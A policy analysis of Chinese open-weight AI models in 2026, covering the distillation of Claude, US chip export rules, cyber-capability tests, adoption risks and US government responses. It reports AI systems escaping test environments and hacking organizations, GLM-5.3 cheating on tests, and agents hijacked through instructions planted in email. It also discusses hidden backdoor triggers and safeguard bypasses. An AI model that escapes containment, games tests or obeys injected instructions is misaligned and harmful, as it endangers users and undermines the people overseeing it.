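Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, thinks distillation "plays a role" in Chinese models' progress but isn't the main reason for it. The American agencies, however, call distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

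The best argument for the agencies' case is the scale of the campaigns. Anthropic has reported nearly 200 million suspect exchanges across several developers. It attributes more than 151 million of these, from May to July 2026, to Alibaba, whose campaign peaked at almost 3 million a day. Companies do not go to this much trouble for data they consider worthless. Anthropic also found in its own research that a model can improve a good deal at coding, reasoning and using tools with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. K3 is strongest at long programming tasks and weaker in science and factual knowledge. One would expect roughly this pattern if it had learned from Claude at work, but also if its developer's best customers were programmers, as they are.

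The amount of text involved, however, may be small compared with a model's training data. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would total 400 billion tokens. Moonshot trained K2 on about 16 trillion, so the text that all the developers together allegedly took would equal 2.5% of one model's training data. Those tokens would be more useful than average, but a student model must already be well trained to make use of them.

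A company also can't learn how to build K3 from Claude's answers. They don't describe Claude's weights or architecture, while Moonshot has described K3's architecture in its own papers. K3 outscored Fable on three of the nine coding tests on K3's model card. Fable's safeguards contributed to one of those results, but a model that had only imitated Fable would not be expected to outscore it on any. A model trained on another model's answers can surpass that model if its developer also trains it on tasks with checkable answers, which takes a lot of computing power and little text from Claude.

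Ball's view fits this evidence better than the agencies'. Distillation probably saved Chinese developers months of work on some skills, and perhaps helped K3 get as close to Fable as it did, but it does not account for most of what they have built.

American developers' defenses against distillation are now a better test of the agencies' claims about how much Chinese models depend on it. The developers watch for suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and change what their models reveal. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers get by around 90 to 99%. If the agencies are right, the reductions hold, and other American developers achieve something similar, Chinese models should soon fall behind in the skills that distillation teaches.

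The test won't give a clear answer. A cut of 90 to 99% from Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave between 1.5 and 15 million, more than DeepSeek used to improve its small models. Developers can also buy saved conversations from resellers who never asked the users for permission. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) concluded in July that US efforts to stop distillation would fail. Anthropic's October figures make that less certain, though Anthropic designed the defences itself.

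### The servers in Thailand

Kratsios's claim about chips combines two acts (acquiring servers and accessing them remotely) that American law treated differently in July. A Chinese company that acquired GB300 servers needed a licence even if it kept them in Thailand. The Commerce Department confirmed in May that this had been the rule since 2023 for any company that was headquartered in China or had a parent headquartered there (Tolomia, 2026). Remote access was much less restricted. Commerce had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and until November its controls did not bar data centres abroad from renting chips to Chinese customers, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

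So Moonshot may well have broken no export rule if it rented GB300s from a Thai company that had bought them properly, but it almost certainly broke one if it owned the servers through a front company. Kratsios alleged both, but he gave no supplier, number of chips or date, and said only that Moonshot had "likely" trained models on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, told The Information that week that it was formally investigating whether Chinese companies were getting advanced American chips.

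Moonshot normally rents its computing power. Besides the Alibaba chips it already uses, it reportedly prefers overseas providers. This makes sense because a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand could legally install Nvidia's newest chips, while one in Beijing could not. A ban on renting abroad is therefore a bigger threat to a company in Moonshot's position than the existing ban on buying chips.

### What the November rule covers

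The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on November 15. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19 even though the public can comment on it until January 19. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

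The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds two licence requirements. The broader one applies to anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries count too. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

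The other requirement depends on the country. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS sees too high a risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

Some invented examples show how the requirements fit together:

| Case | Licence needed? |
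|---|---|
| A Moonshot subsidiary in Singapore buys B300s | Yes, as before the rule |
| A Malaysian company buys B300s to serve Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company installs B300s in Malaysia for the same customers | No, but the exporter has to report it |
| A German data centre buys 1,000 B300s to rent to Moonshot | Yes, because of the customer |
| A German data centre buys 50 B300s to rent to Moonshot and has no other Chinese customers | No |
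| A Norwegian data centre was already renting 1,000 B300s to Moonshot before November 19 | Yes, by February 17, 2027, to keep doing so |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 B300s in Japan to recommend products | No, because recommendation systems are exempt |

A data centre that buys chips for German customers can't later rent them to Moonshot without a licence, because the rule also covers changes of use.

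"Significant volume" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H200s, or two to three hundred of the faster B300s. Sites that operate as one linked system count as one data centre.

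This limit is low for training but fairly high for inference. If Moonshot rented 760 H200s, ran them at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and trained K3 on no more text than it used for K2, the main stage of training would still take about a year. But two to three hundred B300s are enough for three or four of the 64-chip clusters that Moonshot recommends for running K3. Inference is also easy to divide among separate providers, because one customer's request doesn't depend on another's, whereas chips training one model have to exchange results constantly.

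Open weights may also help Chinese developers get around the limit on inference. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. When Amazon runs K3 for its own customers, the computing power goes to them, and most are not Chinese companies. BIS might argue that a host that shares revenue with Moonshot works partly "for" Moonshot. That reading would be strained, but a host's lawyers would probably want the question resolved before the host signed an agreement with Moonshot.

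John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Other countries have more reason to object. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all founding members of WAICO, now need Washington's permission to put the newest American chips in a national data centre, even one that serves no Chinese company. A government that downloaded K3 to become less dependent on the United States would still need an American licence for the machines to run it.

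A third part of the rule makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. By contrast, the October draft of China's own export controls promises automatic licences to Chinese companies that have their chips made abroad. Even with quick approval from Beijing, a Chinese designer could soon be unable to find a factory willing to risk taking its order.

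### The first effects and the Megaspeed listing

Nvidia had started to limit rentals to Chinese customers before the rule appeared. In early November, it told data centre companies abroad that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Downing (2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*) reported that B300s were already so scarce in China that the black-market price of a rack had reached $2.8 million. Nvidia then warned its customers that the new rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

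A week after the rule took effect, owners were reportedly trying to resell thousands of B300s. A dealer called GPU Mart blamed the rule for the surge, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. If these are chips that data centres can no longer rent to Chinese customers, the rule is having an effect. But the chips still need buyers, and a vendor in Shenzhen told a newspaper about customers in Russia and Iran, so at least part of this trade ignores export controls. The rule could move some chips from data centres where American officials can find them to a market where officials can't.

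On November 25, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, a list of organizations to which exports need a licence. Several belong to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a large buyer of Nvidia chips. For these seven companies, the licence requirement covers everything under American export rules, not only advanced chips, and refusal is close to automatic.

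The official reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips to unauthorized users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the government did not claim to have proved any diversion. Commerce has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but Bot Mutiny found no report of charges. One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Reuters. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to use every legal means to protect its reputation.

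The list includes Megaspeed's Thai company, but so far this does not support what Kratsios said about GB300s in Thailand. The listing does not identify any chips that reached unauthorized users or the places where this happened, and it does not mention Moonshot.

### Delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Reuters has reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, has been delayed and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not come out until mid-2027. If the American controls work, they should cause delays like these.

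The rule can't be the main cause yet. It had been in force for only about two weeks by early December, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February 17 to get a licence. Nvidia's own limits were only a few weeks older. Moonshot's chip shortage, which began well before K3's launch, is a more likely cause, at least for K4. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving its current customers and training its next model.

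A K4 release in mid-2027 would also keep Moonshot to its current pace, since K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026. That is slower than the American companies, which have been releasing new leading models every few months, and Moonshot may have hoped to speed up. On this evidence, the controls may have prevented it from speeding up rather than slowed it down.

### Huawei, Europe and more efficient training

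Huawei is the obvious alternative to Nvidia, and its chips are already useful for inference. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle a substantial amount of live traffic for V4.1 Flash, TechNode reported. DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run the model on them. Two of Huawei's systems can run K3.1 Pro. Z.ai has a data centre that uses only Chinese chips, according to The Next Web.

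China's developers need far more of these chips than there are. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so the main obstacle is the number of chips Huawei can make. Huawei's best chips also use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

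Using Ascend chips for inference would still help with training, because Nvidia chips no longer needed to answer customers' questions could be used to train the next model. This may be the most useful thing Huawei can do for Moonshot in the next year. Training a frontier model on Ascend chips alone would be much harder, since a fault or a slow connection in one part of the cluster can hold up thousands of chips.

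Chinese companies can also apply to import weaker Nvidia chips. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications for chips at about the H200's level case by case. An H200 has less than half of a B300's processing score, but large numbers of them would still be useful. The combination of US policies is odd, because a Chinese company might get permission to install H200s in Shanghai while a data centre in Munich needs a licence to rent it large numbers of the same chips.

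Renting chips in Europe would help Moonshot only to a limited extent. European countries are not among the five that now need licences for all advanced chips, so their data centres can expand more easily than Malaysia's. But the licence requirement based on the customer applies everywhere. A European provider could rent Moonshot a few hundred B300s without a licence, which would help with inference but not much with training K4. Larger contracts would need approval from Washington, and a provider that went ahead without approval would risk its own supply of chips.

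More efficient training is the only substitute for chips that American officials can't restrict through licensing. If Moonshot had only half as many chips for K4 but repeated the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency that it reported for K3, it could still do the equivalent of 25% more training than it did for K3. But American developers are also becoming more efficient, and they have more chips. They can read about Moonshot's improvements too, because it publishes them. Efficiency can keep Chinese models improving under the controls, but it is unlikely to close the gap with American models without another advantage.

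### What would show that the controls work

The amount of computation used to train the next Chinese models will be better evidence of the chip controls' effect than the models' release dates, because a company can always meet a deadline by training a smaller model. Outsiders can estimate that computation from the published weights and the amount of training text, if Moonshot discloses the latter. If K4 used several times as much computation as K3, that would mean Moonshot had obtained the chips to train it. If K4 were no larger than K3 and were trained on about the same amount of text, the controls would probably be part of the reason.

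BIS's licensing decisions after February 17 will also matter, because "case by case" could mean that most existing rentals continue or that nearly all of them end. Rental prices should give an early sign. If Chinese companies lose access to large overseas clusters, chips should become more expensive to rent in China and cheaper for everyone else.

The effects of the chip rule and the new defences against distillation will be difficult to separate, since they arrived within about six weeks of each other, but they should affect developers differently. A developer that is short of chips trains smaller models, releases them less often and turns away customers. One that has lost access to Claude's answers can still train a very large model, but it should have more trouble with long programming tasks and tool use, where Chinese models have been closest to American ones. K3.1 Pro came too early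 to test this, because Moonshot launched it only 11 days after Anthropic announced its results and must have collected most of the training data before then.

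## Security risks of publishing and adopting Chinese weights

Anyone, including criminals, can download an open model, so publishing one that is good at hacking is a risk even to people who never use it. Organizations that adopt a Chinese model also run the risk that it will expose their data, follow an attacker's instructions or slant its answers. K3 was not an especially strong hacking tool when it came out, but Z.ai published a much stronger one, GLM-5.3, about a month later.

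### K3's hacking ability

The British and American testing bodies examined K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights. Their joint assessment relied on two tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench measures how well a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the test from 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model earns points for milestones, from crashing V8 to making it run any code the attacker wants.

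Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that K3 earned 32% of the points, while the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 never reached the last milestone, which the American models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3 was far behind the best models, but not far behind those Anthropic and OpenAI were selling in the spring. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives ExploitBench scores of 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These scores are only roughly comparable with those in the joint assessment, where GLM-5.2 scored 24% rather than 21%.

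The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it averaged about step 15 in the other nine. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. A model that reaches step 17 has therefore probably done less than half the work.

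These results are preliminary, and the tests could overstate or understate K3's ability. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run company. But each attempt ended after 100 million tokens, and an attacker with more money could keep going. There were only ten attempts, so K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

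The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards. That is the right way to compare skill, but ordinary customers can't switch them off. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. An attacker in July would have had to choose between K3 with its full capabilities and a more skilled American model that blocked much of this work.

K3's low score is surprising because it was close to the American leaders in programming. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the score. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of them. That is possible, but Moonshot may simply not have trained K3 much on hacking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking, and that model improved a great deal.

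AISI planned to run its wider set of tests on K3 once the weights were released, but there was no sign of the results by early December. The main follow-up came from Frontier Security, an American company, which reported in August that K3 had escaped from one of AISI's test environments. K3 did not go on to attack other organizations. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that the lack of guardrails "makes this a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Missing guardrails make a model easier to misuse but not more skilled, and the government tests are better evidence of K3's skill.

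### Why publication can't be undone

When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards in June, Anthropic added a new filter for all users. Moonshot could add a filter to its own service, but not to the copies of K3 on other people's machines. It also can't see how people use those copies or cut off their access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

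A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. Refusals also don't cover every request that could lead to harm. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. Unless someone states a criminal purpose, such a task looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or the software's owner.

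GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

K3's size limits the danger somewhat. An attacker needs a server full of the newest chips to run it privately, and renting access leaves records with the host. GLM-5.3 is easier to run because it has only 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

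### How long defenders have to prepare

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that is right, defenders have that long to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched a model that was almost seven months older, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

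A newer estimate is similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models on an Epoch AI index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The lag can be shorter on a single test. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. AISI had warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos brought, and GLM-5.3 nearly did so on this test.

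*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Someone then has to fix each flaw and get users to install the fix. A few months may be enough for Google to fix Chrome, but a hospital with old equipment needs longer.

### What Z.ai and Moonshot did about the risk

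Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise on cyber tasks. On August 14, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because the model had become so good at this, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring.

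Tests after GLM-5.3's release confirmed that it was strong. CAISI found it the most capable open model for cyber work. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as the previous version (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but not past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so there is reason to be cautious about its comparison of safeguards, but the two government bodies reached their conclusions about the model's abilities separately.

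There is little public evidence so far that attackers have done much with GLM-5.3. On October 6, more than a month after its release, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects wrote that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of such reports is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran in private.

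Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these changes, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

The reduction is modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better than K3. But the reduction may last longer than a trained refusal, because an attacker would have to teach the model skills it never learned. It also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need the same skills.

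### Where an adopter's data goes

An organization that uses Moonshot's app or API sends its data to a company that must obey the Chinese authorities. The organization also has to trust Moonshot itself with that data. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, some customers' text went to an American company they had not chosen.

Running the weights on local machines avoids both problems, as long as the surrounding software doesn't send data out. CAISI did something similar when it tested GLM-5.2, using servers it controlled instead of Z.ai's API. If an outside host such as Amazon runs the model, the data goes to the host and normally not to Moonshot, though an adopter would need to check the contract to be sure.

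The table shows which risks depend on where K3 runs.

| Risk | Moonshot's service | Another company's servers | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot sees the data | Yes | Not normally | No |
| Someone else changes or withdraws the model | Yes | Yes, but the customer can switch hosts | No |
| Attackers hijack an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weights contain hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
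| The model gives censored answers | Yes | Yes, without Moonshot's own filters | Yes, but the user can retrain it |

Local hosting also gives the adopter more work. A bank that runs a public chatbot on K3 has to provide its own filters, watch for abuse and keep the servers secure.

### Agent hijacking

An AI agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers. A stranger could hide an instruction in a message, such as to forward the user's passwords. If the agent obeys, the stranger has hijacked it. The instruction arrives in the email, so the attack works the same way whether the model runs on a server in Beijing or on the user's own computer.

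In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents based on the most secure of DeepSeek's 2025 models were 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals), the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

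GLM-5.2 did much better less than a year later. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none worked. When an automated system kept developing new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. The DeepSeek figures are therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general. A buyer also can't infer K3's resistance to hijacking from them, and the joint K3 assessment covered only its ability to attack.

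An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 violated instructions and cheated in tests by the security company Irregular. The "excessive proactiveness" that Moonshot admits in K3 is a similar problem. The sensible precaution is to give an agent access only to what it needs and to make it ask permission before it sends, pays or deletes anything.

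### Hidden behaviour and unknown training data

A developer could train a model to behave normally except when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, a programming model might usually write sound code but leave a flaw in any file that mentions a certain ministry. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the testers would have to guess the trigger. There is no public evidence that K3 contains such a trigger, but it is very hard to rule out. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include a test for one.

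The unknown training data that concerned James Landay in Krywko's article could include private information, copyrighted text or documents that someone planted to influence the model. The leading American companies don't publish their training data either, and their customers can't inspect the weights. But a large customer can negotiate a contract with an American company and hold the company to it, whereas K3's licence excludes all liability.

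A more ordinary danger is downloading weights that someone other than the developer has altered. Many Qwen downloads are of versions that third parties uploaded. Downloading from the developer's official page avoids this problem.

### Political censorship

Chinese models sometimes repeat the government's positions or avoid subjects it considers sensitive. CAISI found that DeepSeek's 2025 models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did.

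A model's political bias can depend heavily on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and it showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. These results would give a Chinese-language school in Malaysia more reason to worry than an Algerian ministry working in Arabic, though K3 may behave differently.

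CAISI is not a neutral judge. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". It tests models for Chinese political narratives but not American ones. However, it also published GLM-5.2's good results in resisting hijacking, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to make Chinese models look bad.

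Local hosting removes any filters that a Chinese company applies to its online service, but it does not change what the model learned in training. An adopter can fine-tune the model to answer more openly and test the result with questions that matter to its users. A factory that uses K3 to read repair manuals has little need to do either.

### Open models in defence

Open models can also help defenders. In July, closed OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment attacked Hugging Face. The company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, which keeps sensitive records in-house and avoids the risk of an outside company's filter blocking the investigation as a suspected attack.

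Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Z.ai argues that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software should have the same tools as the organizations Anthropic selected for Mythos. Many companies depend on that software, but a volunteer with no budget is unlikely to get early access to a restricted American model.

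In the same article, Papadatos calls Delangue's argument overstated. Ransomware attackers can change their methods in a week, Papadatos says, but a hospital can't change its defences that fast. This is a good objection to publishing the strongest hacking models straight away. It is less persuasive against publishing older ones such as GLM-5.2, which helped Hugging Face even though it was well behind the best American models.

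Closed models can endanger outsiders too. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed in the summer that their models had escaped from test environments, and that some went on to hack other organizations. The safeguards on the companies' public services did not prevent this. A closed developer can at least shut down a model that misbehaves on its own servers, which Moonshot can't do with a downloaded copy of K3.

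## How the United States has responded to Chinese open models

Neither the US government nor Moonshot can recall downloaded copies of K3. But Washington can punish the developer, keep Chinese models out of government, test them for flaws and support American alternatives. By early December 2026, it had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek and threatened to do much more, but private American companies could still use Chinese open models.

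Many American companies use Chinese open models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer. The chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase has promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to a press report quoted on Slashdot.

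These details about Airbnb and DoorDash come from an investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published on November 20. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

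Like phone-network equipment, Chinese models can be hard to remove. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. The chairmen point out that models are also harder to find than radio equipment, because anyone can rename them and build them into other products. But a phone network needs its supplier for repairs and updates, while Airbnb runs its copies of Qwen on American servers and could keep doing so if Alibaba disappeared.

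### Threats and delays

The strictest proposal in Congress is a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in January 2025. According to TechInformed (2025), it would forbid Americans to download models such as DeepSeek's R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, fines of up to $100 million. Hawley was the only sponsor, and LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after the Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee.

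The administration has had a narrower measure ready since 2025, when a committee of officials from several departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June, citing Reuters, that the administration then held off on listing them because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing.

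K3's launch revived the idea of penalties. The week Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that for covert, industrial-scale distillation, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*). Congress was already considering a similar bill, which Representative Bill Huizenga drafted in April. It would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organizations that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctions against them (Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026)).

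The government has not carried out the threat. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation. The seven companies that the Commerce Department listed on November 25 are in South-east Asia, and there was no sign by early December that it had listed Moonshot. Donald Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November, which gave the administration another reason to wait.

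### What a listing would and would not stop

The Entity List restricts only what companies may send to a listed organization, so listing Moonshot would not make it illegal to download K3. If the Commerce Department did list Moonshot, an American supplier would need a licence to sell it chips, software or unpublished technology. Moonshot already can't buy the best Nvidia chips, and a listing would probably also end its chance of importing the weaker ones that Washington now considers case by case.

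Americans still use models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025. The listing may have slowed Z.ai's training by making hardware harder to get, but the company has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July. Axios wrote that listing Chinese laboratories would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", but Z.ai's case suggests otherwise.

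Full Treasury sanctions would go much further by barring Americans from doing any business with Moonshot. The Commerce Department could also use its powers over foreign technology to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. The table compares the three measures.

| Activity | Entity List | Full Treasury sanctions | Commerce ban on hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
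| An American supplier sells Moonshot chips | Needs a licence, usually refused | Forbidden | Not affected |
| Amazon shares its K3 revenue with Moonshot | Allowed | Forbidden | Ends, since Amazon can't host K3 |
| An American fund buys Moonshot shares | Allowed | Forbidden | Not affected |
| An American company runs its own copy of K3 | Allowed | Legally unclear | Allowed, unless the ban also covers private use |
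| A bank in Jakarta runs its own copy of K3 | Not affected | Hardly affected | Not affected |

Sanctions would therefore hurt Moonshot more than many of its users. The company would lose its share of Amazon's K3 revenue, its American subscribers and its American investors, just as it was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. But Airbnb and DoorDash pay Chinese developers nothing, so the Treasury would have no payments to block. The exemption for information that Peter Harrell has pointed to would determine whether they could legally keep using models they had already downloaded.

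In 2024, the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to ban Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, from making new sales and providing updates. It did not punish customers who kept the software they had, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so most had to replace it anyway. A similar ban on Chinese open models would put much less pressure on the companies that use them, because a language model that sorts support tickets will do the job just as well next year without updates.

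### Government purchasing

The government has more control over what it uses itself. Since June 30, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies has barred Alibaba, Baidu and other listed companies from direct defence contracts. The list now has 188 names, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denies having military ties and has threatened to sue. The ban does little to keep out Alibaba's Qwen, however, because a defence supplier can download the model without signing a contract.

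The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order is dated July 24, but the department did not make it public until October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover their national security systems.

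One of the department's reasons was that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities could access American data. This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app but a weak one to remove a copy of its model running on an American agency's own machines. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticised the "overstretching" of national security (ABC News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, 2026), as Xi had in Shanghai.

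The order concerns only DeepSeek, so an agency that removed V4 could replace it with K3. Several members of Congress want a broader ban. In 2025, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would require the government to keep a public list of AI models from adversary countries, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) that the act would ban all such models from federal systems.

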